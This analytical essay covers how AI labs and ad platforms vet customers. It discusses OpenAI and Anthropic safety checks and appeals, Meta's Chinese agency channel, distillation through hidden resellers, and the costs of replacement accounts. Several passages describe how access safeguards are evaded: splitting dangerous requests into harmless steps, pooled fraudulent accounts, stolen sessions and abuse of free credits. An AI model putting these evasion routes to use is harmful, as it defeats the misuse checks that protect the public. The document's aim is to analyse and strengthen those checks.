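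OpenAI's default response to suspicious activity depends on the type of danger. For its models with the strongest cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI may revoke access while it reviews the activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. The restriction appears to last seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner can contact support.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a more lenient process for GPT-5 and later models, where the concern is mainly biology and chemistry. A customer that repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning by email. OpenAI cuts off access only if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. This gives a wrongly flagged biology firm time to fix the problem before it loses access, whereas a wrongly flagged security firm may lose access for a week. The biology rule is less lenient than Meta's mistake prevention, because OpenAI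 can refuse individual requests before the deadline.

OpenAI can also hold a single answer instead of a whole account. It sometimes runs an extra automated check on a biology or cybersecurity request before responding, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. If the request passes, the customer faces only a short delay. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks legitimate work, the customer can send support the request's identifier and a short description of the task. The check works only if one request is enough to reveal the danger. An attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking steps might pass every check, so OpenAI would have to look at the whole account.

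A hold on an API account can also affect people who did nothing suspicious, because one company's product may serve thousands of users. OpenAI therefore lets developers attach a "safety identifier" to each user's requests. OpenAI may suspend a whole organization for one user's suspicious cybersecurity requests, but if the developer has supplied identifiers, it may suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. The user may fare worse under this system, because in its general safety checks OpenAI blocks an identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation, and says it currently cannot unblock one.

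### Review times and appeals at the labs

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which reviews security professionals who want fewer restrictions on their work, had a single target review time of seven business days in October 2026. A later version of the program's page sets a target of two days for the lowest tier, two weeks for the middle tier and none for the highest. Reviews for the middle tier are running late because of high demand. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait if they qualify for it, which makes a slow review much less disruptive for honest applicants. Those Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days.

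Anthropic also requires, by default, that people be able to review automated safety flags on these customers' activity. Amazon Bedrock doesn't support such reviews yet, so Anthropic limits the programme there to organizations with an exemption from its data-retention rules.

Customers whom Anthropic has already banned have no comparable timetable. They can log in and fill out an appeal form, and an organization on hold can request a review, but Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives no deadline and warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Anthropic does publish the results of appeals, in its reports for the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026:

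| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Appeals rose from about 280 to 2,200 a day. At ten minutes each, the number of full-time reviewers needed would have risen from six to about 46. With only six, the backlog would have grown every day.

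The success rate of appeals tripled, which could mean Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them. The number of wrongful bans is also uncertain, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. That is probably much too high, since spammers who open thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal each ban. The figures also don't separate API customers from chatbot users.

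OpenAI lets users appeal warnings, suspensions and permanent closures, but promises no deadline for a decision. Its vetting for restricted cybersecurity models is stricter. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, support told a rejected applicant that this check allowed neither retries nor appeals. The applicant had tried four or five times because the page kept telling them to try again.

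An approved customer can run into the same problem. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user described losing access to Daybreak Blue, one of OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity programmes, after more than a month. According to the user, OpenAI confirmed that a technical fault had caused this and asked for a new identity check, which found them ineligible. Support said it could not restore the earlier result. Another user reported the same problem on 19 August. Two complaints can't show how common this is, and the new check may have found a real reason to refuse. But if the first approval was correct, no reviewer had the power to reinstate it.

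## Agencies and resellers that hide the real customer

Document checks, fraud scores and human reviews all apply to the account holder. An ad agency may hold the account its clients use, and a reseller of model access holds the account its customers' requests pass through. The ad platform or model provider can therefore vet the account holder thoroughly and still know nothing about the person who writes the ad or sends the request. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through agencies, and Anthropic says that the labs copying its models generally reach them through resellers.

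### Meta's agencies in China

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Because those companies can't easily access the platforms, Meta pays 11 large Chinese agencies a commission of roughly 10% to find advertisers and run their ads on agency accounts. These agencies also share their accounts with smaller ones, which, according to the Reuters series republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, work for a changing roster of advertisers who deal with neither Meta nor the top agencies.

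Suppose a seller of bogus health supplements hires a second-tier agency. That agency has at least the seller's phone number. The top agency knows the second-tier agency, and Meta knows the top agency. Meta could check the documents of every company it pays without learning that the seller exists.

Meta's advertising revenue from China rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of the 2024 total, or roughly $3.5 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The rate was probably higher among the agencies' smaller clients. The retailers Shein and Temu, which Meta did not treat as a source of the fraud in its documents, together spent about $17 million a day in mid-2024, or about $6.2 billion a year. If none of the banned ads were theirs, about 29% of the revenue from all other Chinese advertisers came from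 banned ads.

The agencies had little reason to turn such clients away. An agency that places $100,000 of ads earns about $10,000 even if the advertised product doesn't exist. Agencies also used the "mistake prevention" that kept their flagged ads live to attract clients. One official partner promised an 80% lower chance of suspension than with regular agents.

### What Meta's consultants and staff found

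In 2024 Meta hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its Chinese business produced so much banned advertising. A consultant posed as a customer and talked to the specialists who place such ads. Propellerfish reported that buying an account was "trivially easy" and that loan sharks financed some campaigns. One specialist said, "Violation or not, it doesn't make much difference for us." The consultants also blamed Meta's policies for encouraging corruption in the market.

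People who sell a service to rule-breakers have an incentive to exaggerate how easy it is, and Reuters did not report how many such sellers the consultants interviewed. The comparison with other platforms is more informative. Google and TikTok also sell ads in China through networks of agencies, but Propellerfish found that TikTok was stricter than Meta and that Google required thorough identity checks. If that is right, selling through agencies does not have to hide clients as completely as it did at Meta.

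Meta's staff took their own sample in May 2025, during a spike in violations. They found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than 75% of that spending came from accounts with partner protections. Meta spokesman Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts as a result.

The 75% figure shows that enforcement has to cover partner accounts, because a crackdown that spared them would have missed at least three-quarters of the harmful spending in the sample. It does not show that protected accounts were worse than others. Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through the top agencies, so protected accounts may have made up 75% of the honest spending too. Meta would have to publish protected accounts' share of all Chinese ad spending to settle this.

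Vetting the agencies did not solve the problem either. When Meta readmitted 4,000 suspended second-tier agencies in late 2024, they brought in $240 million a year, roughly half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules, according to Fortune (2025). Meta had verified these agencies, but they spent only about $60,000 a year on average, so many were probably tiny businesses with little to lose from another suspension.

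### The Reuters test purchase

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, one of the two Reuters reporters, tried to buy scam ads through this channel. He set up a flimsy website and Facebook pages for an invented crypto business, used his real name, and looked for agencies that would run its ads. He found willing agencies within minutes, some of them in Meta's directory of "trusted experts".

Horwitz bought accounts from three resellers, based in Vietnam, Hong Kong and Estonia. The first two were official Meta partners. Each asked whether he intended to follow Meta's advertising rules. He said he did not and showed them the ad. All three took him on for a slightly higher commission. Each account cost $30 or less to set up, paid in cryptocurrency, and was ready within hours. Each displayed the name of the agency that supplied it. Two of the names led to top Chinese partners of Meta, while Meta said the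 third was not an official partner.

Horwitz's ads showed cash raining down on a man at his computer and advertised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software offered ten more variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income", but Horwitz declined them. The first ads went live within 20 minutes. Over a week they reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and more than three dozen people inquired. Horwitz told them that he was a reporter and that the returns were too good to be true.

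He had planned to spend about $300. If he spent it all, he paid about 1.5 cents per person reached and about $8 per inquiry. The account cost $30, close to the $20 or more that a verification company had quoted Meta for checking one advertiser. A fraudster could therefore hide behind an agency for about what Meta would have paid to identify him.

Horwitz's early test without an agency, in which Meta immediately shut down a flagged ad, is a rough control for the experiment. The result fits the idea that agency accounts protect scam ads, but three purchases are a small sample, and Horwitz did not say whether the software ever flagged the ads that ran. Those ads may have passed review, in which case the software failed and the protection made no difference.

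Meta's system kept one advertiser's ads out of Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires verification, even though his accounts came through agencies. So Meta can check the advertiser behind an agency when it has to.

Meta told Reuters that its policy forbids its Chinese partners from working with agencies or advertisers outside China, and that it would investigate the cases Reuters had raised. Shortly before Reuters published its report, Meta deleted the partner directory and said it was reviewing the programme. It also said that it had dropped some Chinese agencies for misconduct, and that over 18 months its automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many banned ads the systems missed. The policy against foreign clients evidently did not stop an American reporter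 from using accounts that carried Chinese agencies' names.

### Anthropic's February 2026 report

Resellers of model access hide the real customer from AI labs in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Labs normally use distillation on their own models. Anthropic objected because its terms forbid this use and because it does not sell access to Claude in China.

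The labs bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other frontier models through large pools of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, which a single busy developer could easily reach, so a volume limit per account would have caught very little.

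Anthropic looked instead for patterns across accounts. One request for help with data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure to work out which lab was responsible. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

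| Lab | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic gave for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request details that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request details that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request details, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

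MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in these attributions but did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't check them. It also used the report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Anthropic is in a good position to know what the accounts did, but it had to infer who was behind them, and the evidence for that looks strongest where it led to named staff.

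None of the three labs had responded publicly or to media requests for comment when TechInformed covered the accusations. Lawfare reported that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that the industry uses distillation widely and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese AI. Distillation is widely used, but that doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

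In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six firms, including all three from February. This supports Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the labs told them. China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

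### When a lab becomes the hidden reseller

The numbers have grown since February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, produced more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. The June letter had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because Anthropic can link requests to a lab long after they arrive.

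Anthropic also found that some labs were hiding customers of their own. It says that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. That user did not know Claude was involved, and Anthropic learned about the user only from the request itself, not from the account details.

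According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, so Anthropic suspects that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' conversations with them. SenseTime had bought similar transcripts from data vendors. A reseller that can sell its customers' conversations can profit even if it sells access at a loss, which may partly explain why some resellers charge so much less than the labs.

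### The rule on majority-owned companies

A Chinese company could once have opened an Anthropic account through a subsidiary abroad. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred such subsidiaries, wherever they operate, if firms based in unsupported regions own more than half of them, whether directly or through other companies. Singapore is a supported country, for example, but a firm with an office and staff there can't use Claude if a Hong Kong holding company owns 60% of it and a Beijing company owns all of the holding company.

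To apply the rule, Anthropic needs to know who owns a customer, and a passport or certificate of incorporation may not show that. Company registries help, as they did when Reuters looked up the owner of Beijing Tengze. But a shell company with no visible link to its parent, such as the one Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, could pass. The rule therefore works best on subsidiaries that answer ownership questions honestly. It also doesn't cover a reseller's customers, so a firm owned entirely by Singaporeans satisfies the rule and could still sell Claude to anyone.

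### Why the provider sees only the reseller

Zilan Qian (2026) argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that resellers undermine the assumptions behind account-level safeguards. Identity checks help only if the provider can connect conduct to a person, and a suspension helps only if it ends the user's access. When a customer goes through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's connection and account rather than the customer's, and other suppliers can replace an account it closes.

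Qian also disputes that this market exists mainly to serve Chinese labs. Its customers include professors, students, hobbyists and software companies, who typically pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. A provider that detects a reseller is therefore likely to find mostly ordinary people behind it. A malicious customer can hide among them, and closing the reseller's account would cut off many people who wanted help with their code.

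A reseller can make a flag much less informative. Take the earlier example of a test that catches 99% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. When each account has one user, a flag multiplies the odds of malice by 99. Now suppose that 100 people share an account and the software flags it if anyone's requests fail the test. If false alarms are independent, the software flags an account with 100 honest users 63% of the time and an account with 99 honest users and one malicious user 99.6% of the time. A flag then multiplies the odds that the account contains a malicious user by only about 1.6, and it doesn't identify that user.

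OpenAI's safety identifiers solve the problem of hidden customers when developers cooperate, because each user gets a separate record. But an undisclosed reseller can supply one identifier for all its customers or invent new ones.

Still, Anthropic identified the labs behind some resellers, so Qian's argument needs qualifying. Distillation is unusually easy to notice because a lab has to send a great many similar requests. Someone who wants one dangerous answer leaves no such pattern, but people also reveal a lot about themselves when they ask a model for help. In one case from the September report, an account that looked like a single user was a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One of them had used Claude to draft a grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The application specified the kind of laboratory that would do the work, which is more than an ad would have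 revealed.

### An audit of hidden resellers

Customers of a hidden reseller can't tell whom they are dealing with either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German information security research centre, looked for such services in academic work for their paper *Real Money, Fake Models*. They started with 2,113 papers from two AI conferences in 2024 whose code was public. Of these, 92 had code that called commercial models, and 21 of the 92 (23%) used at least one hidden reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until no new services appeared. They found 17 resellers, used in 187 papers.

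Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of the 17 resellers. Only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A lab that wanted to sue a reseller, or ask it who its customers were, would often have nobody to contact.

The researchers tested three popular resellers in depth. Each sold access to the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 combinations of reseller and model. The researchers sent each one a set of probing questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46%) matched the wrong model, and three more gave answers unusually far from those of the model the reseller claimed to be selling. When the researchers tried the method on systems they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged systems running the correct model 3% of the time. At that rate,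 about one of the 24 would have failed if every reseller had supplied the model it advertised, so chance can't plausibly explain 11 failures.

Some of the 11 are hard to explain as cheating, though, because four of the matches were to a larger or newer model than the customer had asked for, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Others look much more like fraud. Two of the three resellers' versions of GPT-5 resembled a small model that anyone can download.

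In the study, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google but only about 37% through each of three resellers, even though the identity test matched the model correctly at all three. The resellers may have changed its settings or cut its answers short, but the audit could not establish the cause. A reseller's product can therefore differ from the original in ways other than model substitution.

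When a reseller substitutes a weaker model for the frontier model a malicious customer paid for, the customer gets less help and may not find out until a hard task fails. This can reduce misuse, but labs can't rely on it. The audit did not cover Claude, and the labs that Anthropic accused clearly received the real model, because otherwise the exchanges would not have appeared in Anthropic's records.

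### Cloud providers, aggregators and hidden resellers

Many intermediaries are lawful. Zhang and colleagues left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, as well as OpenRouter, an aggregator that lets customers reach many companies' models through one account, because both disclose where requests go. These businesses differ from hidden resellers in what a lab can find out and whom it can hold responsible:

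| | Cloud provider | Disclosed aggregator | Hidden reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position under the lab's terms | Authorized | Resells openly, usually by agreement | Breaks the lab's terms |
| Who could identify the user | The cloud company | The aggregator, if it checks | The reseller, if anyone |
| What the lab can do about abuse | Ask the cloud company to act | Ask the aggregator to remove the user, or end the agreement | Ban the accounts it finds |

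A lab may know that requests come through an aggregator without knowing which customers sent them. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists cloud providers and aggregators among the channels that Chinese labs used, and says that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. An aggregator may do this because many customers want privacy. It could withhold a customer's name but attach the same random code to all of that customer's requests. The lab could then see that one customer had sent 50 worrying requests and ask the aggregator to investigate.

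### Remedies

The most obvious fix is to make each intermediary identify its own customers and pass the information up the chain. Taiwan comes close by requiring platforms to verify payers as well as advertisers. But Horwitz's purchase shows the risk of leaving the check to intermediaries. All three resellers asked him the right question, then ignored his answer because it had no consequences for them.

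A platform could find such resellers by repeating the experiment. Buying a $30 account and $100 of ads from each of the 4,000 readmitted agencies would cost about $520,000, or 0.2% of the $240 million a year they brought in. Agencies would soon learn to expect test customers, which is partly the aim, since a reseller can't easily tell a test from a real fraudster.

Making resellers liable gives them a reason to act on the answer. Meta has tried a mild version: in early 2025 it began cutting commissions for agencies that brought in too many bad ads. Reuters found little sign that many agencies had changed their tactics. This is not surprising if the worst outcome for an agency is to lose its commission on the bad ads that Meta catches. Suppose Meta catches a share c of them and the commission is $10 for every $100 of ads. The agency earns an average of (1 − c) × $10 on each $100 of bad ads,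 which is always more than zero. To make bad ads unprofitable, Meta would have to add a penalty F for each $100 it catches, large enough that

cF > (1 − c) × $10.

F must be more than $30 if Meta catches a quarter of the bad ads, and more than $90, nearly the full price of the ads, if it catches a tenth. A small agency could close and reopen under another name instead of paying, so the liability should fall on the 11 top agencies, which have a continuing business to protect and could drop the second-tier agencies that cost them money. The same reasoning favours holding cloud companies and aggregators responsible for abuse of models. That liability would have little effect on the people behind most hidden resellers, because nobody can identify them.

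Companies can also restrict resale itself. Meta stopped verifying new Chinese agency partners in 2023, lifted the freeze in 2024 and reimposed it late that year. A freeze blocks new agencies but leaves existing ones in place. The labs' terms already prohibit reselling API keys, but hidden resellers ignore them. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, a US congressional investigation found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries even after American labs tightened their controls.

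A ban on resale is still useful because a lab can enforce it without proving that anyone did harm. Showing that 100 strangers share an account is probably easier than showing that one of them is malicious. Anthropic can require identity verification when its systems detect signs of unauthorized resale, and it bans accounts that fail.

Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it says fraudsters exploited most often to create accounts. Like Meta's agency accounts, these routes gave benefits to customers the company had some reason to trust. Privileged channels need stricter checks than ordinary ones because fraudsters gain more by getting into them.

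Resale is hard for labs to define. Like a reseller, a software firm that builds a customer-service product on Claude passes on requests from thousands of people whom Anthropic has never vetted, and selling to such firms is much of what an API is for. One workable test is how much of what the model can do is open to the firm's users. A firm whose product only answers questions about train tickets needs to do little checking of its users. A service that lets users ask the model anything is reselling access, even if it doesn't call itself a reseller, and a lab could reasonably expect it to know who its users are.

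## Banned customers who return with new accounts

A customer whose account is banned can open another. In May 2025, Meta staff proposed closing some Chinese ad accounts that ran $2.8 million of banned ads a month, but noted that the advertisers could soon move to accounts Meta had left open. "It's likely the revenue will return," they wrote, according to the Reuters series republished by The Pulitzer Prizes.

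Whether a banned fraudster comes back depends largely on the price of a new account. That price is a useful measure of vetting because it includes everything the checks force a fraudster to buy, such as a phone number, a stranger's passport or an account old enough to look respectable. If a platform adds a check and the price stays the same, fraudsters have probably found a cheap way around it. Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed people who had fought ad fraud inside platforms. They argue in *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, a report for the British regulator Ofcom, that a platform's defences need to make fraud "not worth the effort" but don't need to be perfect.

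### When returning pays

Returning pays as long as the expected income before the next ban exceeds the cost of a new account. Let r be the fraudster's daily income after paying for ads, b the chance of a ban each day and C the cost of the account. If the chance never changes and bans come at the end of the day, an account lasts 1/b days on average, so returning pays when

r/b > C.

Suppose a fraudster makes $200 a day and faces a 20% daily chance of a ban. The average account then lasts five days and earns $1,000. If each account costs $30 to set up, the most that Horwitz paid per Meta agency account, the fraudster would go through about 73 accounts a year, spending $2,190 on them and earning $73,000. Replacing banned accounts would cost the fraudster 3% of earnings, too little to deter them.

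| Daily chance of a ban | Average life of an account | Income before the ban | $30 setup cost as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | $4,000 | 0.75% |
| 20% | 5 days | $1,000 | 3% |
| 50% | 2 days | $400 | 7.5% |
| 100% | 1 day | $200 | 15% |

Even if the platform always bans the account at the end of the first day, the fraudster makes a $170 profit. To make a $30 account unprofitable through faster bans alone, the platform would have to ban it within about 3.6 hours.

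Microsoft's search engine, Bing, came fairly close to that. *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud* (DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues, 2017) examined two years of Bing's advertising records. The median fraudulent account lasted less than a day, and 35% of closures came before the account had shown a single ad. Of the accounts that did show ads, Bing closed most within eight hours and 90% within four days. At $200 a day, eight hours of advertising would earn about $67, still more than twice the $30 setup cost. These figures probably understate how long fraudulent accounts last, because the researchers could count only the fraudsters Bing had caught.

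Fraudsters kept signing up, and some may have been returning after bans. Generally, more than a third of each day's new accounts proved fraudulent, and by the end of the study more than half did. Yet clicks and spending from fraudulent accounts nearly halved over the same period. This suggests that quick bans can limit the harm from fraudsters without deterring them.

The same condition applies to a model API, but the benefit of access may not be daily income. Someone who wants help with a single attack may get it before being banned, so only the price of the first account matters. If the attack is worth $100,000 to them, raising that price from $30 to $300 makes little difference. A higher price is most effective against abuse that earns little per account, such as spam.

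### What replacement accounts cost

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents. Sellers filled 70% of orders within a day, often with accounts they had registered weeks earlier. Twitter found these accounts hard to spot because no one had misused them yet. It eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused.

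The researchers then used their purchases to learn how the sellers' software named and registered accounts, and found several million more that matched the patterns. Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the 27 sellers' accounts. The researchers immediately ordered another 14,067 accounts, and 90% of them were already suspended. Two weeks later, only 54% of a new batch were already suspended, because the sellers had restocked.

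Listed prices did not rise much, but the price of a working account did. If one account in ten works, a buyer paying 4 cents per account spends 40 cents for each one that works. Two weeks later, a working account would have cost about 9 cents. The price would have been lower still if sellers replaced dead accounts, though one complained that all his stock was gone. The operation did little harm to honest users. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent too.

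How much a check raises an account's price depends on what the seller must buy to pass it. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than those without one, but the difference was less than 2 cents. Phone checks seemed to raise prices more. Some of the same sellers asked 10 cents for a Facebook account without a verified phone number and 45 cents to $1.50 for an account with one. The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't confirm that the Facebook accounts worked.

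Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) used the same approach in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, buying 4,695 Google accounts that had passed a phone check and examining 300,000 others. Slides on the study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), list prices of $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 within a month, so each surviving account cost about three times the listed price.

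During the study, the price of accounts fell by 30% to 40% as sellers exploited free internet phone services. In January Google blocked some of the numbers from these services and limited the rest, along with numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to verifying one account each. The price returned to its earlier level. In a batch the researchers bought in April, the share of accounts registered through the most abused carrier was 12%, down from 80%. Some sellers had moved to internet phone services the team had not seen before.

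Google's response only restored the defence to its earlier strength. Blocking whole carriers would have hurt many honest people, because more than 90% of the accounts at seven of the eight most abused carriers were good.

A newer index, described in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, covers far more of the market. It tracks what sellers charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. The underlying paper, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 sellers, kept the ten with the most web traffic and calculated prices from four at a time.

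Over the year to July 2025, the average phone verification code cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. If a platform checks advertisers only with a phone code, a false identity may therefore cost less than a dollar.

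As with Twitter accounts, the listed price can understate the real one. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, because platforms can recognize virtual numbers more easily than ordinary SIM cards. At a 21% success rate, the real price is almost five times the listed one unless the seller refunds failed attempts.

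The index compares countries, so it does not show what happened when a single platform tightened its checks. The closest case is a Russian law against registering accounts for other people. By September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers but still sold numbers from other countries. Prices also respond to demand. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean that a company's checks have improved.

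### Sold, rented and stolen accounts

Fraudsters can also take over someone else's established account. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one marketplace, compared with 3,112 that earlier researchers found there between 2019 and 2021. The asking prices totaled $366.7 million, or about $14,400 per account, but the 1,590 sales that disclosed a price averaged only about $730. Buyers of these accounts want an audience, while a fraudulent advertiser may be more interested in the account's history. According to Gurley and Allen, a record of honest activity helps an account evade software that looks for spam from new accounts.

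A rented account still belongs to its original owner. If the platform repeats its identity check, the owner can pass again because their details are true. Horwitz rented his agency accounts, and someone using one reseller's official WhatsApp account later offered him $500 to help create fake American accounts.

A fraudster who steals an advertising account can get free ads. Gurley and Allen describe how a thief who takes over a musician's old account can run ads on the musician's credit card until somebody notices. Their interviewees said that thieves look for accounts that are verified or have a history of advertising, and tend to avoid large companies because those watch their accounts more closely.

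Thieves have used ads to target advertisers. In January 2025, Malwarebytes' *Microsoft advertisers phished via malicious Google ads* (2025) reported that impostors had run Google search ads to try to steal logins for Microsoft's advertising platform. Days earlier, Malwarebytes had found a similar campaign against Google's advertisers. The victims may also have to compensate their customers. In AdExchanger's *People Managing Google Ad Campaigns Are Getting Their Accounts Seized By Scammers*, three agencies and consultants said they had immediately offered to reimburse clients and were following up with Google.

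Thieves also target AI accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he had not authorized, and an organization whose bill reached nearly $1 million. Kirk works for Okta, which sells sign-up and login protection. Okta's researchers analysed data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid login sessions for technology and AI companies, as well as dozens of working API keys. A thief with a valid session doesn't need the password or the second login step.

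An identity check at sign-up can't prevent account theft, because the stolen account belongs to a real customer who passed the check. It may even make theft more attractive by raising the price of the alternative. If verification raises the cost of a new account from $1 to $50, a stolen account is the cheaper option whenever it costs less than $50, rather than less than $1.

### Free credits and bulk sign-ups

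Free credit for new customers also offsets the cost of a new identity. Okta reported in 2026 that it had found more than half a dozen underground services selling AI access at a steep discount. Okta profits if companies worry about fake sign-ups, but part of its evidence comes from the resellers' own websites, where they explain their low prices.

One reseller pooled accounts that had received the $100 credit Amazon Web Services offers new customers. It charged users 5% to 15% of the official price for Claude, so it earned $5 to $15 from each $100 of credit. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users.

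If Amazon's credit is worth F to the fraudster, the net cost of a new account is C − F. With a 26-cent phone code and a credit worth $10, that cost is about minus $9.74, so a banned customer would profit from opening another account even if it earned nothing else. A check that added $5 to the cost would still leave the reseller a profit, but one that added $15 would make the scheme lose money.

Offers to startups are worth much more. Another service claimed to run on startup credits, and a sample answer on its website appeared to come through Google's cloud. Anthropic gives startups credits of $25,000 to $100,000. At the same resale rates, these would be worth between $1,250 and $15,000, so a fraudster could afford to set up a convincing company to get them. A check that is adequate for a $100 credit could be far too weak for startup credits.

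Okta also recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service that offered free trials. They came from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 each. Okta's technical post dates the attempts between June 2023 and July 2026, which works out to fewer than 100 a day, while Kirk puts them in a single month of 2026, or about 3,500 a day. Neither account gives the number that succeeded.

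A scammer offered Okta's researchers a ready-made account on the same video service for $40, claiming that it would last longer than a hacked one. In the Twitter study, Thomas and colleagues found that somebody logged back in to 10% of the accounts after the researchers had bought them, and that 6% were resold. Such cheating makes evasion somewhat more expensive, and it also makes one seller's asking price weak evidence of what an account really costs.

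### Raising the price

The simplest remedy is to withhold free credit until the customer passes an identity check, and to give it only once per person. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees put the price of an ID check at about a dollar, far below the $20 or more that Meta was quoted for verifying an advertiser. Both are much less than a $100 credit. Students and hobbyists who don't want to hand over a passport would have to pay for their first requests or go elsewhere. Fraudsters could still rent identities, so the credit would have to be worth less than it costs to rent one.

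Platforms can also link a new account to a banned one. Gurley and Allen report that the strongest evidence is a match in device, internet address or payment details. One match is not enough, because people move house, relatives share accounts and businesses get new credit cards. Blocking a payment method is useful even when it doesn't identify anyone. According to DeBlasio and colleagues, fraudsters who run out of their own cards have to use stolen ones, which banks and card companies help to expose when the real owners dispute the charges.

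The interviewees also suggested refusing disposable payment methods, such as prepaid cards. This would make each return more expensive for a fraudster, but it would shut out honest customers who have no ordinary bank card or want to keep their purchases private. A person who shares a computer with a banned customer may also have to prove that they are a different person.

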